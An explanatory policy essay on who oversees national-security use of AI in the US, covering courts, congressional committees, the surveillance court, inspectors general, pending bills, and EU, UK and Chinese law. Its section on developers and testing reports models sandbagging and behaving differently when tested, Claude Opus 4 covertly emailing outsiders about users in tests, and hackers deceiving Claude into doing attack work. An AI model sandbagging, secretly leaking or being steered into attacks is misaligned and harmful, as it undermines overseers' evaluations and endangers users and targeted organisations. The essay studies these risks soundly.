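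The full D.C. Circuit may still reconsider. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) says a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The government opposes a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). That argument is hard to accept because the D.C. Circuit said in April that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" and that it had found little precedent on them.

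Other companies have only some of Anthropic's advantages. The next official who blacklists a developer can avoid insulting it online, and a small contractor may go out of business before a judge rules.

### How much should judges defer?

One argument for courts deferring to the government on national security is that it has more expertise. An intelligence agency can compare one suspicious message with thousands of others, while a judge sees a single dispute and has no staff to assess foreign threats. A trial can also reveal how the government found someone, which would help others avoid detection. And if a judge wrongly blocks a military measure, soldiers may die, and voters can't remove the judge.

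An official's expertise gives courts good reason to accept his forecast about a foreign army, but little reason to accept his reading of a statute, which is a judge's own speciality, or his account of why he punished a critic. Secrecy makes review harder, but judges already handle classified evidence in criminal trials. Courts also can't rely on voters to hold a president responsible for a search the public never hears about.

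Officials also have an interest in hiding their mistakes. In January 2005, police at San Francisco's airport detained Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, because her name was on the No Fly List. The government fought her lawsuit for years and invoked the state secrets privilege. After a trial in December 2013, the judge found that an FBI agent had misread a form and ticked the wrong boxes. Ibrahim could sue because the police had visibly detained her. The translator's file might contain an equally simple error without any such event to reveal it.

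AI weakens the argument from expertise in cases like hers. A judge has some reason to trust the experience of an analyst who reads her emails and finds them suspicious, but an analyst who merely accepts a flag he can't explain has added little judgment for the court to respect. An agency could respond by showing that it had tested the model and knew how often the model flagged innocent people. A judge could examine those tests in private without learning the name of any source. The judge could then defer to the agency's view of the threat while still asking whether the model was accurate enough to justify what officials did to her.

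## Who checks government use that never reaches a court?

Most uses of AI in national security never lead to a lawsuit, because nobody outside the agency hears about them. The people who then have to catch mistakes and abuses include members of Congress, surveillance court judges, auditors, government lawyers and employees who complain. Few of them can both see what an agency is doing and stop it, and several of their offices have lost people since January 2025.

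In the earlier example, a Pentagon officer has a model use purchased phone location data to rank people by how many anti-war protests they attended. The table shows who might find out and what they could do.

| Check | Could they see the search? | Could they stop it? | Condition in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and armed services committees | Only if someone tells them | Yes, by passing a law or withholding money | Republican majorities until 3 January, then Democratic ones |
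| Surveillance court | No, because the office bought the data | No | Working, but its yearly review of Section 702 is due to end in March 2027 |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Only if the search concerned terrorism | No | One member out of five |
| Inspectors general | Yes, if they audit the office or get a complaint | No, but they can report it | Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025 |
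| Department lawyers | Yes, if the officer asks for advice | Usually, by calling it unlawful | Hegseth removed the top Army and Air Force lawyers in February 2025 |
| Pentagon testing office | Probably not | No, but it can report that a system works badly | Hegseth cut its staff from 94 to 46 |
| Whistleblowers | Yes, if they work nearby | No | The executive enforces most of their protections |

### Congress's committees

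The National Security Act requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. The armed services committees oversee the military. These committees have the strongest powers of anyone in the table, because they can draft a ban, withhold money or subpoena officials. But most of what they know comes from the agencies, and an office that considered the protest search routine would have no obvious reason to mention it.

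Committees can also apply pressure without banning anything. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), the Senate's draft defence bill would restrict officials' travel until they meet set objectives. But Congress would also give up some information under a provision in this year's defence bills eliminating roughly 40 reporting requirements.

Adam Smith, the Democrat in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee from January, has said that overseeing the Pentagon will be the top priority for the committee's Democrats. According to Greenberg Traurig, he wants more public testimony from senior officials, a restored investigations subcommittee and a review of contracts awarded to private companies. Such a review could cover the AI agreements.

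A Democratic majority won't necessarily want tighter limits on surveillance. Jim Himes, who will chair the House Intelligence Committee, has promised "aggressive" oversight, according to Banner and Backbone's *Will Congress Renew Warrantless Spying Before Democrats Take Over?* But he has urged Republicans to renew Section 702 before his party takes control, even though he expects a "very different" version to pass if they wait. Privacy groups oppose early renewal because they would lose their best chance of winning a warrant requirement.

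### The surveillance court and its outside advisers

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the government's rules for collecting and searching messages before approving them, which makes it the only outside body in the table that regularly stops things in advance. Its judges normally hear only the government's side, but outside advisers now comment on every yearly Section 702 certification, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026).

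These advisers have changed at least one rule. In 2024 Congress expanded the use of Section 702 data to vet foreigners who want to enter the United States. An adviser warned the court that vetting could reveal Americans' identities. The NSA now generally passes on information about an American only if it is necessary to protect against terrorism or drug trafficking and appears to contain significant foreign intelligence. The Volokh Conspiracy post reasonably argues that these limits may be too strict, because border officers might not learn the name of an American who smuggles drugs with the traveller.

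The court's March 2026 ruling on search filters shows that its judges can catch a technical way around the rules, but outsiders have found it hard to learn what they decided. In April the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish the order within 15 days, the Congressional Research Service notes. In the autumn Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff were still asking for an explanation and the names of the officials responsible for the delay, according to a WIRED report excerpted in Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. Members of Congress gained some access to the court's proceedings in 2024, but they are still arguing with the Justice Department over the conditions of that access.

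The court doesn't review purchased data, interception under Executive Order 12333 or AI in targeting.

### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

Congress made the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board an independent agency in 2007 to check that efforts against terrorism respect privacy and civil liberties. Its members can read classified files, which has helped them uncover violations of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. They can publish findings and advise, but they can't order an agency to stop anything.

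In January 2025 the White House asked the board's three Democrats to resign within two days, and Trump dismissed them when they refused. That left one member, the Republican Beth Williams, and the board needs three for a quorum. Williams said in February 2025 that the board could not officially open new projects until two more members joined her (Hendrix, 2025, *Watching the Watchers*). The staff can continue old projects and prepare for new ones, but the board can't formally begin an investigation of frontier models.

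Two of the dismissed members sued. Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them in May 2025, writing that an unlimited power to remove members would make the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his order while the government appealed, then held the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*.

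In *Slaughter*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal. The reasoning covers agencies that wield significant executive power, according to *Supreme Court Won't Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* (National Law Review, 2026). The privacy board only investigates and advises, so its members have a better constitutional argument than the commissioners had, but their statute doesn't explicitly protect them. Their lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that Congress showed it meant to protect them when it took the board out of the president's executive office and deleted a key clause from the statute, according to *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The case was still pending in mid-November.

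The staff has continued to publish. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) came out on 2 April, shortly before Section 702 was due to expire, and lists Williams as the board's only member. The staff found that almost two-thirds of the president's daily intelligence briefings in 2025 contained Section 702 information. They also warned that FBI agents might be missing threats because they had become reluctant to search the data for Americans.

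Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, dismissed the report as "a BethCLOB report", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). Having only one board member doesn't make the staff's findings wrong, and the staff had access to classified evidence that the critics lack. But a full board also gives readers the opposing arguments. In 2023 it split three to two over whether searches for Americans should need a court's approval, and both groups published their reasons. Williams was in the minority then, but by 2026 she was the only member, so no other member could publish a dissent.

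The staff also said that the FBI now records each use of its filter as a search. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the court's concerns in March extended to tools at the NSA and other agencies, so someone who read only the staff's findings on the FBI could easily have underestimated the problem.

### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

An inspector general audits a department from inside. The Pentagon's inspector general can read classified records, interview staff and report to Congress, and so could find out what the officer asked the model. But the defence secretary can block an audit of intelligence or operational matters if he decides this is necessary to preserve "national security interests". Congress must then be told.

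On 24 January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful that September but did not reinstate anyone, partly because Trump could have given notice and dismissed them again. In October 2025 the Senate filled a separate vacancy by confirming an inspector general for the whole intelligence community.

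The Pentagon inspector general's office kept working under an acting head. In December 2025 it reported that Hegseth had broken department policy by using his own phone and a commercial messaging app to send details of planned air strikes in Yemen, so an inspector general's office can still criticise the secretary. But two senators had asked for that investigation after a journalist published the messages, and nobody is likely to publish the officer's questions to a model.

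The first warning of a secret use would probably have to come from an employee. Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If the inspector general finds it credible, the agency's head has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. The law's definition of an urgent concern excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters". A colleague who thought the protest search was legal but dangerous might therefore not qualify, though she could if she thought the officer had lied about his purpose.

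The process can also take much longer than 21 days. An employee complained in May 2025 about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, but members of Congress couldn't judge the complaint for themselves until they saw it in February 2026, about nine months later. The inspector general's office had found the allegations against Gabbard herself not credible, and officials blamed the delay on the material's high classification.

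Employees also risk their careers. The law bans retaliation against intelligence whistleblowers but leaves enforcement to the president. In a speech to generals in September 2025, Hegseth promised "no more anonymous complaints". He argued that people had used complaints to attack good officers, which surely happens sometimes. But when few people know about a classified program, a complainant without anonymity is easy to identify and punish.

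### Military lawyers and testers

Military lawyers review new weapons and advise commanders on particular attacks. They often see a proposed use before it happens, which almost nobody else in the table does. They can't veto a commander's decision, but most officers won't act on a plan their lawyer has called illegal.

In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he didn't want lawyers who acted as "roadblocks". In September 2025 the Pentagon approved sending up to 600 military lawyers to serve as temporary immigration judges. Neither step changed the law, but a lawyer who has seen her superiors dismissed has more reason to approve a doubtful use of AI, and outsiders can't measure how often this happens.

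The Pentagon's operational testing office checks whether major systems work under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said the office duplicated other testing and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. There was probably some duplication, because each military service also tests its own equipment. But the services want to field the systems they buy, and Congress created the office in 1983 because it didn't trust them to judge their own weapons.

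### The 2024 rules and what replaced them

On 24 October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. An accompanying framework prohibited some risky uses and classed others as high-impact. For high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system, train its operators and keep monitoring it, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

The prohibited uses included tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, inferring someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, and removing humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons. The high-impact uses included labelling someone a suspected terrorist and using faces or other biometrics to track people in real time for military action.

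Some of the bans had obvious gaps. The officer with the protest data could say he was looking for foreign organisers, and so was not tracking people "solely" for protesting. Other bans covered only conduct that was already "unlawful". The framework was more useful for high-impact uses. Before an agency used a model to label people as terrorist suspects, it had to find out how often the model was wrong, which the law did not clearly require.

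President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum, which gave the framework its authority. The framework has therefore probably lapsed too, though agencies may have kept some of the internal rules they wrote to carry it out. Under Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, the Pentagon and other agencies were to refine the Pentagon's rules on responsible AI and issue an AI assurance standard for intelligence agencies (Pistillo and Stix 2025, *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*).

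The public can't easily see how these agencies use AI. Civilian agencies must publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, which listed more than 1,700 for 2024. National security systems are exempt, and the Pentagon and intelligence agencies don't have to list individual uses. A detailed list could help an adversary work out what an agency can do, but publishing the number of uses in each broad category, such as "analysis of Americans' data", would reveal very little.

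### The double black box

In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor who advised Biden's National Security Council, argues that AI makes secret agencies much harder to oversee. The first black box is the model, whose reasoning even its developers can't fully explain. The second is the agency using it, which hides what the model is for and how well it works. Deeks worries that officials may not know whether their systems are effective or lawful, and that Congress and the courts will have even less chance of finding out. She suggests that Congress require the president to approve the riskiest uses and notify legislators, much as he must for covert operations.

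Guariglia also told Congress that trade secrecy combined with government secrecy can keep training data and decision-making processes from plaintiffs and independent auditors. Even an inspector general with every clearance might need the developer's help to find out what a model was trained on.

Deeks's argument is strongest for individual decisions. If a model flags the Chicago translator because of her emails to Beirut, a cleared auditor can read the emails but may never learn which of them led the model to flag her. An analyst can ask the model for an explanation, but the explanation may not match how the model reached the result.

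The argument is weaker for a system's overall performance, because auditors can measure errors without explaining them. They could create messages from 3,000 fictional people, mix in a few fictional spies, and count how many innocent people the model flags. The auditors would need clearances, but nobody would have to understand the model or reveal a real source.

If a model makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent test cases, auditors can be about 95% confident that it wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 innocent people, provided the fictional people in the tests resemble real ones. This is because a model that wrongly flags a proportion *p* of innocent people has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of flagging none in *n* cases, which is about 5% when *p* is one in 1,000 and *n* is 3,000. At an error rate of one in 1,000, the model could still flag up to 1,000 innocent people in a population of a million.

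The Pentagon already tests systems first in a controlled setting and then in realistic operations. In a memo that draws on work at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, Pistillo and Stix propose that agencies decide in advance what results a model must achieve. Agencies would start realistic testing with unclassified data and low stakes, then move to more sensitive work. A model that behaved badly would return to the controlled stage.

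They also accept that no known test can guarantee a model will behave as intended. Some models have deliberately underperformed in experiments to hide an ability, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently once it is over. FAS warned in March 2026 that AI companies lacked mature testing methods for high-stakes security work.

Auditors can also check what officials do with a model by reading its logs. The Justice Department already audits the FBI's recorded searches for Americans every week, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. But an audit covers only what analysts log, and Homeland Security Newswire says they didn't log the searches they made through the filters. Questions put to a model could also go unlogged. A complete record of every question and answer would make Deeks's second box much less opaque to cleared auditors, though the public would still depend on those auditors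 to report honestly.

### Can developers act as a check?

A developer can limit government use by setting a usage policy, training its model to refuse some requests, and placing security-cleared engineers with the customer. Unlike any check in the table, a refusal can stop a search immediately, even if nobody else ever learns of the search. But refusals work only if the request looks harmful, and the government can ask for a version of the model that refuses less.

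Anthropic says it can't see how the military uses Claude on classified networks. OpenAI may see more through its own cloud service, but its engineers with security clearances would be reporting on a customer the company wants to keep.

This dependence troubles the government because a private company's choices shape what the government's tools will do. Pistillo and Stix note that a model that faithfully follows its developer's values can still conflict with a government user's aims in intelligence or cyber operations. They also say agencies should test for behaviours including "covert whistleblowing", in which a model secretly reports its user. In Anthropic's controlled tests, Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed outsiders about apparent wrongdoing by its user.

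The government is right to test whether a model would secretly leak files. If a model openly refuses a task, an officer can appeal or use another tool, but a model that secretly sends files to a journalist could expose an intelligence agent because it misread a document. A model also has no way to verify whether a court or committee has already approved the activity described in the files.

Critics of the government are wary of relying on companies for a different reason, because a company may give in to the government to protect a contract. Guariglia told Congress that it is up to lawmakers to set the rules when the military tries to override guardrails that companies want.

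The Pentagon could use its buying power to get better evidence from developers. Its 2025 prototype deals with frontier developers used a type of agreement in which most terms are negotiable. Pistillo and Stix suggest writing safety tests into such agreements and awarding a full production contract only if the model passes. This would work faster than new legislation, but the Pentagon would choose the tests and could drop them in the next agreement.

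### The bills of 2026

Congress has considered several bills that would turn some of these internal limits into law. Those pending in the current Congress will expire on 3 January 2027 if it doesn't pass them.

| Bill | Key wording | Status | Gap it would close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act | Data the government would otherwise need a warrant to collect | Passed the House in 2024 by 219 to 199, but never became law | Agencies can buy data instead of getting a warrant |
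| Surveillance Accountability Act (H.R. 8470) | Probable cause before federal law enforcement accesses Americans' "private digital data" | In the House Judiciary Committee since 23 April | Access to Americans' data without individual suspicion |
| S. 3893 | A warrant to search Section 702 data using "U.S. person terms" | Introduced | Searches for Americans without a warrant |
| Senate defence authorisation bill (S. 4784) | "Ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" | Blocked since a vote of 50 to 46 on 14 July | No statute governs the review of autonomous weapons |
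| House defence authorisation bill (H.R. 8800) | AI problems in development, testing, procurement, deployment and operation | Passed the House on 22 July | No required central record of AI failures |
| Senator Gillibrand's bill | The use of AI to target nuclear weapons | Introduced on 2 June | The Senate defence bill bans AI launch decisions but not AI targeting |

The data purchase bill would do the most to stop the protest search, because the officer's office would need a warrant to buy the location data if it would need one to demand the same data. But the bill's wording doesn't make clear which data it covers. The Supreme Court has required a warrant for a week of phone location records, but nobody knows whether it would require one for a month of browsing history or six afternoons of location data. Congress could remove this uncertainty by listing the kinds of data it wants to protect.

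The Surveillance Accountability Act might not cover an intelligence office at the Pentagon, because Banner and Backbone describes it as a limit on federal law enforcement. S. 3893 covers messages collected under Section 702, so it wouldn't affect purchased location data. According to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, more than two dozen advocacy groups want a warrant rule and a ban on buying Americans' data, and argue that AI has made reform more urgent.

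These warrant rules might also not cover a model that picks out suspicious people in data an agency already holds. To cover it, Congress would need to define a search by its result, so that singling out an American counts as one. Supporters of Section 702 would object that this might make agents even more reluctant to look for threats. Congress could reduce that risk by letting a model flag possible threats but requiring, except in emergencies, a judge's approval before an analyst saw an American's name.

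Liang reports that the Senate's defence bill protects against domestic surveillance less specifically than separate proposals by Democratic senators, but does more on weapons. It requires supervision and a way to stop a weapon, and calls for fail-safe mechanisms that give operators manual control. It also requires systems to comply with "Department of Defense policy", which the department can rewrite. The testing office would have to check that the systems work against enemies who adapt.

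Both defence bills would create a system for recording AI incidents. The Senate bill's system would cover failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House bill's would also track and fix vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. If a model proposed a hospital as a target and an officer noticed in time, every other unit that used the model could learn of the error from a near-miss report.

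For this to work, both soldiers and developers would have to report problems. A company that discovered a flaw while serving a bank might otherwise keep it from the Pentagon to protect its military contract. Since 1976, US pilots have been able to report many of their own mistakes in confidence and avoid some penalties. A reporting system for AI could offer similar protection for prompt reports, while letting inspectors general and the committees read them. Without that access, the Pentagon would have a better record of its mistakes, but nobody outside it would know whether it had fixed them.

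Congress also wants the military to adopt AI faster. The House bill would create a framework for rapidly approving and deploying models, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The Senate committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. Faster adoption can be compatible with oversight if testing and incident reporting grow with deployment, but the cuts to the testing office make that harder.

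In mid-November, Senator Tim Kaine expected the final defence bill and the year's defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. The spending deadline is 11 December.

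## How do the EU, the UK and China treat national security in AI law?

Congress could limit government AI use by tightening the wording of its statutes or by requiring agencies to get outside approval. The EU, the UK and China use these methods differently. The EU leaves national security to its member states, though its top court has described what the term covers. The UK does not define national security in statute, but its intelligence agencies need a judge's approval to collect or keep data in bulk. China defines the term very broadly in statute and requires no independent approval.

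### The EU AI Act and systems with two uses

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and regulates many others. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not on who runs it, so it covers a private contractor working for an intelligence agency. The same wording appears in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act after the July 2026 amendments.

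The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, deals with systems that have more than one use.

| System | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| A targeting system built only for an army | Outside the Act |
| The same system after the police borrow it | Inside the Act, and the police must make sure it complies |
| Face recognition sold to both police and intelligence agencies | The seller must comply, but the intelligence agencies' own use is outside the Act |
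| A commercial model that an intelligence agency uses | The agency's use is outside the Act |

The exclusion matters most where the Act is strictest. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim. An intelligence agency can hire a private operator to use it without these limits, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The exclusion does not cover Europol or the EU's other security agencies.

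The Act probably does not govern an intelligence agency's use of a commercial frontier model, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Article 2(3) excludes systems "in so far" as they serve national security purposes, and the recital expressly excludes national security uses of a civilian system. A critic could still argue that the Act applies because banks and schools use the same model, so it does not serve those purposes "exclusively".

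A developer that sells to both the public and intelligence agencies therefore keeps its ordinary duties under the Act, while the agencies have none. In January 2026, for example, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a French AI developer. The Act would still cover the products Mistral sells to the public, but not a system it built only for the ministry.

### How the EU's top court describes national security

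On 6 October 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on French and Belgian surveillance laws in *La Quadrature du Net* and on British ones in *Privacy International*. It described national security as a state's main interest in protecting its own "essential functions" and society's most basic interests. The term covers preventing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise a country's constitutional, political, economic or social structures. The European Commission notes that, under later rulings, it doesn't cover road safety or the organisation of the courts. In a 2022 Irish case, the court refused to treat serious crime as a national security threat.

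According to National Law Review's *CJEU restricts indiscriminate access to electronic communications*, the UK and other governments had argued that intelligence work was their sole responsibility and that EU privacy law didn't apply to it. The court disagreed and held that governments may not generally make phone and internet companies keep or hand over everyone's traffic and location data. Digital Watch's *CJEU rules bulk data collection by EU national agencies illegal* explains that governments facing a serious threat to national security may order companies to keep such data, but only to the extent and for the time strictly necessary. The threat must be genuine and either present or foreseeable, and a court or independent body must be able to review the order.

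*La Quadrature du Net* also covered software that scans everyone's phone and internet records for suspicious patterns. The court allowed this under similar conditions, but required a person to re-examine each match before officials act against anyone. In a 2022 case about airline passenger records, it also ruled out self-learning AI that could change its own criteria without human intervention. Frontier models don't normally retrain themselves during use, so they might pass that test. But the court also worried that people couldn't challenge a result nobody could explain, which is a problem with frontier models too.

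These rulings leave a large gap because they apply only when a government makes a company keep, hand over or scan data. If an agency taps a cable itself, EU privacy law mostly doesn't apply, and only national law and European human rights law limit what the agency does.

*The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article published by Verfassungsblog, argues that the exclusion contravenes this case law. According to Verfassungsblog, negotiators settled the exclusion in the final stages of their talks. The objection isn't obviously right, because legislators can usually decide what a new law covers. But the privacy directive in the 2020 cases also excluded state security, and the court still applied it to the companies that had to supply the data. The AI Act's drafters seem to have anticipated this by excluding national security work "regardless of the type of entity" that does it.

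The article is more convincing when it argues that national security is hard to separate in practice from public security, which the police also protect. The Act does not cover an agency that uses a model to look for terrorists, but it does cover a police force that asks the same model the same question.

### What European human rights law still requires

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. Article 3 lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security interests, as long as those activities respect international human rights law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all.

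The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) announced, and Albania became the 21st signatory a month later. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU isn't a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. In June the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still showed no date of entry into force for the EU.

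Campaigners dislike both exclusions. ECNL's *Potential loopholes in new European legislation*, written with the group Stop Killer Robots, warns that governments could use intrusive AI whenever they invoke national security. The older European Convention on Human Rights makes this much less of a problem, because it has no such exclusion for surveillance and people can enforce it in court.

In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights (2021) accepted that governments may intercept communications in bulk, but only with "end-to-end safeguards". It required the following:

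- A body independent of the executive must approve the operation in advance, knowing its purpose and which cables or other routes the agency will probably tap. The body need not be a court.
- The approval must identify at least the categories of search terms.
- If a search term points to a particular person, such as an email address, the agency must record why it needs the term and get separate internal approval first.
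- An independent supervisor must be able to check every stage.
- Anyone who suspects interception must be able to complain to an independent body whose decisions are binding.

The UK's system under a 2000 law failed the first three requirements. A minister alone issued the warrants, and the applications didn't have to list categories of search terms. Analysts had to justify each term in writing, but nobody had to approve in advance the terms aimed at particular people. The court found violations of the rights to privacy and free expression, according to Monckton Chambers' *ECHR Grand Chamber Issues Landmark Judgment on Surveillance and Data Protection* (2021).

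The judges were less concerned about the UK's broad grounds for interception. They reasoned that narrowly defined grounds protect people only if other safeguards make officials stick to them, and that a system with broad grounds can be lawful if its safeguards are strong enough.

The *Big Brother Watch* ruling is about search terms, but an agency can ask a model to find suspicious relationships without naming anyone. On the court's reasoning, the approval should describe the kinds of question the agency will ask the model, because those questions, like search terms, determine whose messages an analyst sees. No European ruling has yet applied *Big Brother Watch* to a frontier model.

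### The UK relies on approval instead of a definition

British statutes use "national security" without defining it, and governments have preferred to keep the term flexible. A former oversight commissioner said that in practice it covered threats to the safety or well-being of the state and attempts to overthrow or undermine parliamentary democracy. Ministers could change this guidance more easily than a statute.

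British judges give the government a lot of room to apply the term "national security". In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v Rehman* (2001), the home secretary wanted to deport a Pakistani imam he accused of supporting militants in Kashmir. A specialist immigration commission had held that the imam could endanger national security only by threatening Britain or its citizens directly. The House of Lords, then the highest court, disagreed. Lord Hoffmann wrote that what serves national security is a matter of "judgment and policy", not a question of law.

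This deference has limits. In 2004 judges in the House of Lords accepted the government's claim of a terrorist emergency, but they still examined its response and ruled against detaining foreign suspects indefinitely without trial.

The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires more outside approval. Before MI5, MI6 or GCHQ can intercept communications in bulk, a minister must sign a warrant and a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve it after considering whether it is necessary and proportionate. The agencies also need a warrant to keep a large dataset about people who are mostly of no interest to them, even if they bought it. A 2024 amendment added a similar rule for examining such datasets on another organisation's computers. These rules require warrants for much of what US agencies can do with purchased data on their own authority.

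The 2024 amendment also loosened the rules for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. Once a commissioner has approved a category, an agency can add datasets to it without asking again. The agencies had complained that the old rules made it hard to train AI on material anyone could find online. The looser rules are reasonable for an encyclopedia but less so for millions of social media posts, and much depends on how broad a category the commissioners will approve.

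Anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can see secret files and order an agency to destroy data. The complainant doesn't need to prove that an agency watched him, so the Chicago translator in the earlier example would have a much better chance of a hearing in London. But the tribunal can act late. In January 2023 it held that from 2014 to 2019 MI5 had broken the rules on storing people's data, and it left the warrants in place.

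None of these bodies sets terms for AI developers. The British government signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July, but neither is legally binding. The Investigatory Powers Act still sets the legal limits on surveillance by British agencies, though a developer's usage policy could add its own restrictions. The government has also obtained unusual access to models. In July 2026, its AI Security Institute and a US counterpart published tests comparing a Chinese model with American models running without their system-level safeguards, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

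That access also depends on the US government. Woodward and Rogoyski note that allied governments had no contractual remedy when they lost access to two Anthropic models after the US export order of June 2026, and recommend that allies negotiate guarantees of access. Those guarantees would have to come from the US government, because a developer's promise couldn't override an export order.

### China's broad definition and duty to assist

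Article 2 of China's National Security Law of 2015 defines national security as the relative absence of threats to the state's power to govern, sovereignty, unity and territorial integrity. The definition also covers the people's welfare, sustainable economic and social development, and "other major national interests". This list seems broad enough to include almost any important public matter.

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. The Data Security Law of 2021 also requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security agencies lawfully demand data. The agencies must follow "strict" approval procedures, but no independent body approves their demands.

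Lawyers for Huawei argued in 2018 that China's intelligence law doesn't let agencies order a company to plant spyware in its equipment, and that cooperation must be "according to law". The law also requires agencies to respect people's rights, which gives this argument some support. But a company would need an independent court to enforce that reading, and Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party.

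Public evidence shows more about how China's security laws affect AI companies' business than about secret orders to those companies. Since August 2023, China has barred generative AI services offered to the public from producing content that endangers national security, and has required security assessments for services that could sway public opinion. The rules do not cover models that are not offered to the public, so they would not apply to an intelligence agency's internal models. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by Chinese firms, partly because Chinese law could force them to share data or help the intelligence services.

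In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services. The official didn't publish evidence. Reuters later found DeepSeek's models mentioned in Chinese military purchasing documents. This doesn't show that the company cooperated, because DeepSeek publishes its model weights and an army can run the models without asking the company.

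Chinese agencies may not need a domestic developer to use frontier AI. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the hackers told Claude it was doing defensive security tests, and that it carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. A duty to assist under Chinese law would not have helped the hackers, because Anthropic is an American company.

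### The same search in Paris, London and Beijing

An intelligence agency wants to use a commercial model to search a month of one city's phone records and list residents who may be working for a hostile foreign service. The phone company holds the records, and the model's developer does not object.

| | France | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the definition stop the search? | No, because espionage can qualify | No, because there isn't one | No |
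| Who approves it first? | The prime minister, after an independent commission gives its opinion | A minister, then a judicial commissioner | The security authorities themselves |
| Who hears complaints? | The Conseil d'État, the top administrative court | The Investigatory Powers Tribunal | Mainly the agency's superiors |

France has let its intelligence services use software to scan phone and internet records for signs of terrorism since 2015, and in 2024 it added foreign interference on a trial basis. If the prime minister wants to authorise a scan against the advice of the intelligence oversight commission, the Conseil d'État must rule first. When the software flags a pattern, officials need a second authorisation to learn whose records produced it. If a government used a model to scan a city's residents, that second step would protect them more than any wording of "national security",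 because most of the people flagged would probably be innocent.

In London, the commissioner could refuse the warrant because using a whole city's records was disproportionate to the purpose, or because the agency hadn't shown how often the model was wrong. He would see the purposes listed in the warrant but not every question an analyst later asked the model. In Beijing, the agency would need approval only from officials who aren't independent of it.

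The definition matters more if the agency wants to find tax cheats instead. Under the EU court's description, this would not be a national security purpose, so the AI Act could apply. A British commissioner should also refuse, because finding tax cheats falls outside the ordinary meaning of "national security", even though the term is undefined. China's definition includes economic development, so officials there could probably make tax fraud fit. A definition can therefore stop an official who honestly states an unsuitable purpose, but one who falsely writes "foreign interference" on the form will get past it unless someone else checks.

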